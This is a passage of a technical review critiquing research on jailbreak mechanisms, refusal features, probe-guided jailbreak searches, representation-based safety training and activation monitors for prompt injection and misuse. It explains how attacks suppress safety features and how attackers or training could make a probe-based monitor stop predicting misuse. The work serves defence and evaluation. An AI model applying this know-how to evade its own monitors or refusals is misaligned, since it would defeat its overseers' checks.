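*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* has the reverse pattern, a measure that correlated with success and an intervention that did nothing. The target was Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP, which is a network that imitates the MLP's output using a small number of active features from a dictionary, here of 4,096. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active features in the first six layers and weighted each link by how strongly one feature influences the next. They paired each of 30 attack prompts with a harmless prompt and compared the two graphs in four ways:

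| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with success | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph deviation | Share of features without a match in the other graph | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Features whose activation fell by more than half | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | Features that appear only under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Change in the strongest paths of the harmless graph | 0.461 | 0.010 |

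For a path $p$, rerouting is the relative change in $A(p)$, the product of the link weights along it:

$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{clean}}(p)|}{A_{\text{clean}}(p)}$$

The score for a prompt pair is the average over the 20 strongest paths.

Four attacks succeeded, and all four led the model from a harmless topic to a harmful request through a linking idea. Among the 11 attacks of this type, the successes had rerouting scores from 0.88 to 1.49 and the failures from 0.12 to 0.67. A random ordering would rank all four successes highest once in 330 times. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose this group after the fact and moved one success into it that their sorting rule had put elsewhere.

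For each successful attack, they then set the three most strongly emergent features to zero and checked the reply for refusal language. Refusal returned in none of the four cases. They infer that attacks spread their effects over many features, which compensate for each other when some are missing.

Four failed attempts are too few to show that an ablation rarely restores refusal. If it restores refusal with probability $p$, it fails four times in a row with probability $(1-p)^4$. The exact 95% confidence interval for zero successes in four attempts runs from 0% to 60%, so the ablation could still work more than half the time. Lowering the upper limit to 10% would take about 35 failures in a row.

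The ablation also had the wrong target. The researchers ablated emergent features, but emergence had no clear relationship with jailbreak success. Rerouting was the measure that correlated with success, and to test it they would have had to restore the altered paths to their original strength.

Leftover emergent features can't explain all four failures either. One successful attack had 12 emergent features, so nine remained after the ablation. But another had exactly three, so the ablation removed every emergent feature in the graph, and refusal still didn't return. Something else sustained compliance in that attack, possibly in a later layer.

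The harmless prompts are also a problem because they were different requests. A typical pair differs in topic, length and harmfulness as well as in the presence of an attack, and any of these differences could change the model's computation. The harmless run also contains no refusal to restore. A better comparison would have been the harmful request without the attack, which the model would probably have refused.

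Even the success labels are doubtful. One reply that counted as a success began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", as many refusals do. The researchers mention a window of ten generated tokens in a footnote and report that longer replies went on to technical content. If they checked the ablated replies over the same ten tokens, they would have missed any refusal that started later. A positive control would have helped, such as adding the refusal direction to the same four attacks to check that the procedure could detect a restored refusal.

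The extended analysis of 500 further prompt pairs, cited in the table of correlations, doesn't replicate the finding. Rerouting was exactly zero for all 500, although 42 of the attacks succeeded. The calculation covers only shared paths, and the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated topics and graphs with almost no features in common. Because rerouting never varied, it couldn't correlate with attack success, as the paper notes. The paper treats this result as a limit on where the method applies. A score of zero is also ambiguous, since it can occur when an attack changes nothing or when there is nothing to compare.

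A second check repeated the analysis of the original 30 pairs with 16 layers instead of six. The correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the rerouting scores from the two versions were unrelated (r = −0.06). The paper attributes this to poor transcoders in the added layers, but the two worst transcoders in its own table are for layers 3 and 5, which were among the original six. Those transcoders explain 21% and 44% of the variance. Poor transcoders are therefore no reason to prefer the original result.

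The abstract overstates the results. It describes tests across several models, a strong correlation and interventions that improve robustness, but all the jailbreak results come from one model, and every intervention failed. The paper's introduction reports the failure correctly.

### How redundancy hides a cause

The paper's explanation could still be right, since redundancy can make an important feature look irrelevant. Suppose refusal depends on two features, and a jailbreak works by silencing both. There are two simple possibilities:

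| Rule | Remove one feature from a refusal | Restore one feature during the jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either feature is enough for refusal | The model still refuses | The model refuses again |
| Refusal needs both features | The model complies | The model still complies |

If either feature is enough, removing each in turn gives two null results, but removing both at once turns the refusal into compliance. More generally, if $\Delta$ is the change in the compliance rate, redundancy predicts

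$$\Delta_{\text{both}} > \Delta_{1} + \Delta_{2}$$

In the roleplay attacks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the features' joint effect was smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Testing every combination is rarely feasible. The 12 emergent features in one attack form 66 pairs and 4,095 non-empty sets.

Compensation is a harder case, because the backup feature stays inactive until the main one is removed. Suppose a model refuses when a refusal score is above 2, and the main feature contributes 3. When the experimenter removes it, the backup's contribution rises from 0 to 2.5, so the model still refuses. Holding the backup at 0 during the ablation would lower the score to 0 and reveal the main feature's role. But a list of the features active in the unedited run would not include the backup.

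Anyone can invoke redundancy after a failed ablation, which makes it a weak explanation without a test of this kind.

### Evidence for backup features

Prakash and colleagues found some direct evidence. They broke hidden states into features with sparse autoencoders, selected features whose directions are close to the refusal direction, and pruned them to smaller sets. Ablating these sets made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma 2 2B comply with 33%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

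Of the selected features, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they seemed critical. This looked like a mistake, so the researchers repeated the ablation with only the active ones. Successes fell to 372 requests in Llama (43%) and 103 in Gemma (12%). Features that contributed nothing in the unedited run therefore began to matter once others were removed, as expected from the compensation example.

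The role of these backup features is less clear. In Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so its hidden state is the same whatever the user asks, and the features can't be detecting harm there. They might make the model more cautious in general, or their activation might be a side effect of ablating so many features at once.

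Another experiment gives some support to the first idea. Prakash and colleagues amplified the features on the opening marker while asking the models harmless questions. Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. Llama produced broken text containing the word "no".

### Features that a jailbreak suppresses

Swain and Dutta report results closer to the second rule, under which refusal needs several features together. In each of five models, they took 50 candidate features that were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones and ablated them one at a time. Ablating the most effective single feature turned 82.5% of the refusals tested in Gemma 3 4B into harmful compliance. Their headline figure, that 78% to 100% of candidates are causally valid, is much less informative, because a candidate counts as valid if ablating it changes just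 one reply in up to 100 prompts.

They also rewrote refused requests with an automated attack until the model complied. The activation of several features fell, by 86% in the largest case, while the features that inhibit them became more active. To test whether inhibition could cause compliance, the researchers left the refused prompts unchanged and amplified the inhibiting features:

| Edit | Change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
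| --- | --- | --- |
| Inhibiting features ×2 | −24% | 9% |
| Inhibiting features ×4 | −35% | 18% |
| Inhibiting features ×8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features ×8 | −6% | 5% |

The effect grows with the strength of the edit and is well above that of the random control. Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is sufficient for compliance. However, the amplified features also write to the rest of the model, so they may produce compliance in some other way. Amplifying them while holding the safety feature at its original level would show whether they do.

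Restoring the features worked much less well. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers took 182 successful attacks and set one feature in each back to its value on the original refused prompt. Refusal returned in 27 cases (14.8%). They infer that refusal depends on many features jointly, which would explain why removing one can stop a refusal even though restoring one usually doesn't bring it back.

That inference is plausible, but many of the 182 attempts didn't restore lost activation. Only three of the ten features had lost activation on the rewritten prompts. Four others were at or near zero on the refused prompt or hadn't changed. The remaining three had become more active, so setting them back meant turning them down, and one of these had the highest rate of restored refusal, 30%. The rates for the three features that the attack had suppressed were 10%, 20% and 25%. A fairer test would restore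 only suppressed features, all at once, and use an equal number of unsuppressed features as the control.

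## Testing a signal as an optimisation target, and using it as a monitor

In steering, experimenters add a direction to a hidden state and choose how large the addition is. An optimiser instead pushes a signal as far as its objective and budget allow, by whatever route is easiest. A signal with a real effect under steering can therefore be a poor target for optimisation. A signal can still make a good monitor even if it has no effect.

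### Why a causal signal can be a poor target

Suppose a steering experiment finds that the refusal rate on attack prompts rises from 20% to 80% as a signal goes from 0 to 4. A straight line through those figures predicts 110% at 6, which is impossible, so the relationship must change above 4. The model might also start refusing harmless requests or produce broken text. An optimiser that maximises the signal will push it past 4, and the experiment can't show what happens there because it didn't test those values.

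An optimiser can also raise the measured signal without a matching rise in the part that drives refusal. Suppose a probe's score is $s + c$, where $s$ drives refusal and $c$ accompanies $s but does not drive refusal. In ordinary attempts the two rise equally, so a score that is 5 points higher means 2.5 more of $s$. Suppose also that the optimiser incurs a penalty of $4a^2$ for changing $s$ by $a$ and $b^2$ for changing $c$ by $b$. The smallest penalty for raising the score by 5 is 20, at $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ (an equal split gives 31.25). $s$ then rises by only 1, which is 40% of the rise that the same score increase indicates in ordinary attempts.

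A third difficulty is that a search over prompts can only reach hidden states that some text produces, and there may be no such state near the one that worked in the steering experiment. Changing the text also changes much besides the signal. For example, a search could lower a harmfulness signal by making the request harmless, and the judge would then record a failure because it compares the reply with the original request.

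These problems take different forms depending on what the optimiser changes:

| Optimiser changes | Hidden states it can reach | How the score can improve without the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Those that some text produces | The new text changes the request, or affects the probe for reasons unrelated to compliance |
| The hidden state | Any, at the edited site | The edit moves a part of the state that later layers don't use |
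| The weights | Those that the retrained model computes | Later layers no longer respond to the signal as they did |

Only the second row resembles a steering experiment. Training can change both the signal and the computation that follows it, so a causal effect in the original model may not exist in the trained one.

Research on stored facts is a reason for caution about the third row. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) used a form of activation patching to find the layers on which a model's recall of a fact depended, then edited the weights of different layers to change the fact. The patching results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. They could still have been right about how the unedited model recalls facts, because the place where a computation normally happens need not be the best place to override it with a weight change. The study didn't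 involve refusal, but it is a reason to test a training target directly even after a successful patching experiment.

### Reaching a probe score without much change in behaviour

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, present a method for training logistic-regression probes and steering with their weights. Their steering experiments show how far a probe's score can move ahead of behaviour. For each prompt and layer, they calculate the smallest edit that brings the probe's estimated probability to a target $p_0$:

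$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p_0) - (w\cdot h + b)}{\|w\|}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The edit adds $\alpha$ times the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the hidden state $h$. If $w\cdot h + b = -2$, $\|w\| = 0.5$ and the target probability is 0.9999, the edit has length 22.4. Because $\alpha$ is calculated to make the probe output the target probability, the edited state necessarily reaches it.

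It did so in 100% of cases for truthfulness, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, in both directions. Between 54% and 83% of the prompt-layer combinations needed an edit. The median edit length ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, depending on the concept and direction, but the longest edit was 249, which is large enough to raise doubts about whether the probe's score was still meaningful.

Gao and colleagues note that a successful probe score doesn't guarantee good output, and they tested sentiment separately. The model continued each of 100 neutral film-review prompts three times. A judge that didn't know which method had produced each text then rated the strength of the target sentiment from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.74 without steering, 2.88 with their method, and 2.14 with directions from a rival method, whose strength they set by the same rule.

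The edits moved sentiment only about 14% of the way to the top of the scale. Even that may overstate the effect, because the comparison includes only the 160 of 300 cases in which the judge found every version valid, so the average excludes any texts that steering broke. The 100% figure confirms that the edit was applied correctly, but only the judge's ratings measure its effect on the model's output.

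### A test for optimisation targets

To find out whether a signal is useful as a target, a researcher has to optimise it and compare outcomes:

1. Run the same search or training with the signal in the objective, without it, and with a random direction in its place. Scale the random direction so that its values vary as much across ordinary prompts as the signal's do.
2. Give each version the same total compute.
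3. Grade the replies to held-out requests with a judge that took no part in the optimisation. For a defence, test harmless requests as well.
4. Repeat every version with several random seeds.

Suppose a developer's usual safety training leaves an attack success rate of 40%. Adding a term based on a refusal direction to the training objective lowers the rate to 28%, while using a random direction instead lowers it to 30%. Only 2 points of the 12-point reduction depended on the choice of direction. Without the random control, the developer would credit the refusal direction with all 12.

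The seeds matter because two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs of each version can measure the difference between them only to within about 9 points, so the 2-point difference would be far too small to detect. Testing one model on thousands of requests reduces the uncertainty about that model but doesn't show how another run would turn out.

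Reversing the objective is another useful control for an attack. If the search works equally well when it pushes the signal in the opposite direction, its success comes from something else, such as trying many variations.

### Searching for prompts with a probe

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) took an existing automatic jailbreak search and replaced its usual score, which requires a full pass through the model, with the score of a probe on an earlier layer. The best probes in the first half of each model separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 99% accuracy.

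On the largest model, Qwen-3.6-27B, the original search succeeded on 89 of 100 requests. One probe-guided version succeeded on 79, and two others succeeded on 82 each. Treating the samples as independent gives a 95% interval of about zero to 20 points for the difference between 89 and 79, so the probe may have made the search somewhat worse and probably did not improve it.

The main attraction of the probes was speed, since they cut the time spent scoring candidates by 60% to 72% per round. But each round also includes generating full replies and judging them, so for the version that succeeded on 79 requests, the average round was only about 29% shorter. That version also needed 24% more rounds. Its average attack took 770 seconds instead of 868, a difference that Collu and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. Comparing the searches by scoring time alone, or at an equal number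 of rounds, would have overstated the time saved.

They also reversed the objective on two smaller models, so that the search favoured candidates the probe scored as more likely to be refused. Averaged over the probes they tested both ways, the success rate on Llama 3.2 3B was 94.8% in the intended direction and 95.3% in reverse. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 89.5% and 89.8%. The starting prompt alone succeeded on 34% of requests for Llama and 4% for Qwen, so the search helped, but the direction of the probe's score made almost no difference.

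The paper reports no reversal for the 27B model, where the control would be most informative. There is some evidence that the choice of score mattered on that model, since searches guided by two first-layer probes, both about 88% accurate, succeeded on only 28% and 32% of requests. But these probes may have steered the search towards bad candidates, in which case a random score would have done better. Without a comparison to a random score, it is unclear how much the better probes contributed.

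Among the better probes, accuracy was also a poor guide to how well a probe worked as a target. A linear probe with 99.5% accuracy led to 73% success, and one with 96.7% accuracy led to 82%. With 100 requests each, chance could explain that gap, but nothing suggests that the most accurate probe made the best target.

The training labels may explain part of the disappointing result. The researchers trained the probes to distinguish harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refused from ordinary instructions, so the training data included no successful or failed jailbreak attempts. They then used the probes in a search over prompts unlike any in that data. Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. The researchers used the same automated judge to stop the searches and to measure success rates, but a person who labelled 100 replies without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it on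 98.

Other internal signals have done better as targets. When Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif favoured a stronger attention signal while optimising new suffixes, the suffixes succeeded more often on unseen requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that interventions based on the internal signals it found to correlate with transfer could increase attack success.

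### Training on harmfulness and refusal directions

A defender can use the same kind of signal to train a model to refuse more reliably. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to show strong harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful requests and neither signal on harmless ones.

They first measured how successful attacks affected the two signals in a late layer. In Llama, an attack that assigns the model a persona left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that disguises the request as a coding task suppressed both. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal, but the refusal signal was active. Optimising the refusal signal may therefore not prevent attacks like PAIR, because the model complied even when that signal was active.

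The training method measures harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at a marker that follows it. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

$$L_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. If $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. The loss stops pushing once both cosines reach 0.5, which limits over-optimisation. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive cosine. A similar loss applies to two further directions, measured over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the model may recognise harm only once it has started writing.

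Chua and colleagues call this coupling, but the two terms in the formula are separate and don't make one signal depend on the other. Training pushes both signals up on the same prompts, in the hope that they will also rise together on attacks the model hasn't seen.

Two other loss terms act directly on the output. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and the other, with ten times the weight, penalises changes in its token probabilities on harmless requests. The researchers update only a small set of added parameters, about 1% of the total for Llama. They recalculate the directions every 200 steps because training changes the hidden states, which makes directions from the original model outdated.

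They compared the result with several other defences. Plain fine-tuning used the same prompts and trained only on the text of the replies. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Circuit Breakers and RepBend both train on hidden states. The table gives average success across four attacks, and the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest:

| Training | Attack success, Llama | Harmless refused, Llama | Attack success, Qwen | Harmless refused, Qwen |
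| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC cut attack success by nearly four-fifths on both models and reduced refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest. On a second over-refusal test, refusals rose from 7.4% to 8.1% for Llama and fell for Qwen. Average scores on five capability tests were almost unchanged. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rates of three attacks fell below 1%.

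RepBend on Qwen shows why attack success can't be the only outcome measured. It had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it also refused every harmless prompt on XSTest, and its instruction-following score fell from 53.6% to 0.4%. Its MMLU score stayed at 76%, so an experimenter who used only MMLU to check for damage, as some of the steering studies did, would have missed the problem.

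Plain fine-tuning achieved about 81% of HARC's reduction in attack success on Llama and 75% on Qwen. HARC lowered the rate by a further 6.5 points on Llama and 12.4 on Qwen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the directions, because plain fine-tuning lacked both the directions and the term that holds the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. The directions are a plausible source of the extra robustness, since that term wouldn't obviously make attacks fail. But the term could easily account for much of the difference in over-refusal. Testing HARC with random directions and every other term unchanged would settle how much the directions contributed to each result.

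Applying the loss only to the prompt or only to the reply reduced average attack success about as much as applying it to both. The model trained with the loss on both refused the fewest harmless prompts, so the evidence for needing both is stronger for usability than for robustness.

HARC lowered the success of the attack disguised as code only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The hidden states for these prompts also stayed close to those for harmless ones. For PAIR prompts, the hidden states moved towards the harmful group, and PAIR's success on Llama fell from 47.0% to 6.0%. Attacks therefore failed more often where training moved the signals. But plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use the directions, shows much the same pattern. It lowered PAIR's success on Llama to 4.7% and raised the code attack's to 45.5%. Both methods may simply do better on attacks that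 resemble their training data.

The paper gives a different explanation, that the loss has little effect on hidden states nearly perpendicular to its directions. The gradient of a cosine doesn't behave that way:

$$\left\|\nabla_h \cos(h,v)\right\| = \frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}}{\|h\|}$$

For a hidden state of a given length, the gradient is largest when the hidden state is perpendicular to the direction it is compared with. The harmful training prompts came from a general safety dataset, so a lack of harmful examples written as code seems a more likely cause than a weak gradient.

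HARC's protection is also easy to remove for anyone who can retrain the model, with about 160 harmful examples being enough to break it. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the change, which also helps to preserve the model's capabilities. They tested HARC only against existing attacks, not attacks designed with knowledge of the method. An attacker who optimises against it may find prompts that keep the signals low, or prompts that raise them but still get the model to comply.

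Adding DPO to HARC gave inconsistent results. On Llama, average attack success fell to 1.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. On Qwen, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time against the combination, about twice the rate for HARC alone. These comparisons use one seed per method. HARC's results varied little across three seeds, but that doesn't show how much the other methods would vary.

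### What a merely predictive signal can do

A monitor reads a signal and blocks the request, flags it for review or sends it to a stronger classifier. None of these actions changes the signal, so the signal only needs to predict the outcome.

In the earlier invented example, the signal S copied a hidden cause A, and setting S by hand left the success rate at 50%. Yet S was on in 385 of the 500 successful attacks. A filter that blocked every attempt with S on would therefore stop 77% of successful attacks, even though S has no effect on whether attacks succeed.

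The monitor still has to predict the right outcome. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the harmfulness filter let through 23 of 27 successful attacks. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an application gives to a model, such as a web page. The model may follow the hidden instruction, which the paper calls a breach, or ignore it and complete the original task. A defence that rejects every injection also blocks cases where the model would have ignored the instruction.

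Their monitor uses attention instead of hidden states. For each attention head, it compares the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the developer's instructions ($S_{\text{ins}}$) with the attention it pays to the outside material ($S_{\text{data}}$):

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instructions and 0.1 on the outside material, $\rho$ is 0.75. One linear probe uses these ratios to detect injections. A second, trained only on prompts that contain an injection, predicts whether the model will follow it. The system rejects a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

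The first probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested, but knowing that an injection is present doesn't reveal whether it will work. The researchers tested Qwen3 8B on sentiment classification with six versions of the developer's instructions and 500 injected prompts for each. The table covers four of the versions:

| Instructions | Breaches without a defence | Resisted injections rejected, first probe only | Resisted injections rejected, both probes | Breaches missed by both probes |
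| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 178 | 100% | 12.4% | 8 |
| L1 | 265 | 100% | 8.9% | 19 |
| L2 | 43 | 100% | 9.2% | 9 |
| L5 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With the L5 instructions, the model resisted every injection, so the first probe rejected 500 prompts without preventing any breaches. The second probe avoided these unnecessary rejections but missed some breaches. Qin and colleagues report the misses as a share of all injected prompts, which was only 1.8% with the L2 instructions. But those nine misses are 21% of the 43 breaches that would otherwise have happened, compared with 4% with the L0 instructions. A developer who expects few breaches should look at both figures.

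A rival method is meant to detect injections by giving the model a known answer to repeat and treating a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Its AUROC was 0.980 on Gemma 2 2B, which was easily hijacked, but 0.500 on all three Qwen3 models, which kept repeating the answer. According to the paper, the method measured the models' susceptibility to injection rather than the presence of an injection.

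Qin and colleagues also found that the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, and they conclude that being aware of an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena. This is weak evidence, because the probes would be expected to share few heads even by chance. The first used about 10 heads in Qwen3 8B and the second typically used 100 to 300, out of more than 1,000. The two probes were also trained on different sets of prompts. The monitor's usefulness doesn't depend on this interpretation.

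### Monitoring a deployed model

Google has used probes to detect misuse in versions of Gemini that are open to the public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on cyberattacks. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations they read. The main difficulty was that they generalised poorly to the variety of real traffic, especially when researchers trained them on short prompts and tested them on long ones.

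In a longer prompt, averaging the probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage more, and using the highest token score creates more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a prompt of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. The Gemini researchers developed new probe designs for long prompts, but found that broad generalisation also required more varied training data.

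In one study, combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. The combination helps when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would then be harmful. Blocking them all would be a poor policy, but a slower classifier could check them using about 1% of the compute needed to check all traffic.

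A monitor only needs the probe's signal to keep predicting misuse or compliance on the traffic the model receives. The signal doesn't have to cause either one. Ordinary changes in traffic can make the signal less predictive, so developers have to retest the monitor when prompts become longer or users adopt new languages. An attacker who can see which requests the monitor blocks may make the signal less predictive on purpose.

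In the invented example, an attacker might find wording that turns S off but leaves A in place. The filter would then stop none of the 500 successful attacks. Its accuracy on past attempts would not change, because those attempts came from people who weren't trying to avoid the filter.

Monitoring a causal signal can offer some protection against attackers who try to evade the monitor. If no attack can succeed unless a particular signal is high, an attacker who lowers the signal also makes the attack fail. The signal must be necessary for success across all the attacks an adversary could try, which an ablation on a few known attacks can't establish. The probe must also measure the signal accurately under attack, or the attacker can lower the probe's score without lowering the signal. Developers should therefore test a monitor against attackers who can see its score. Qin and colleagues included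 such attackers in their evaluation and report that the defence remained strong.

Developers can also undermine a monitor by training the model to lower the monitor's score, because the model may learn to produce the same behaviour with different activations. A second probe that was not used in this training is a partial check, but it may miss the same cases if it was trained on the same examples as the first.
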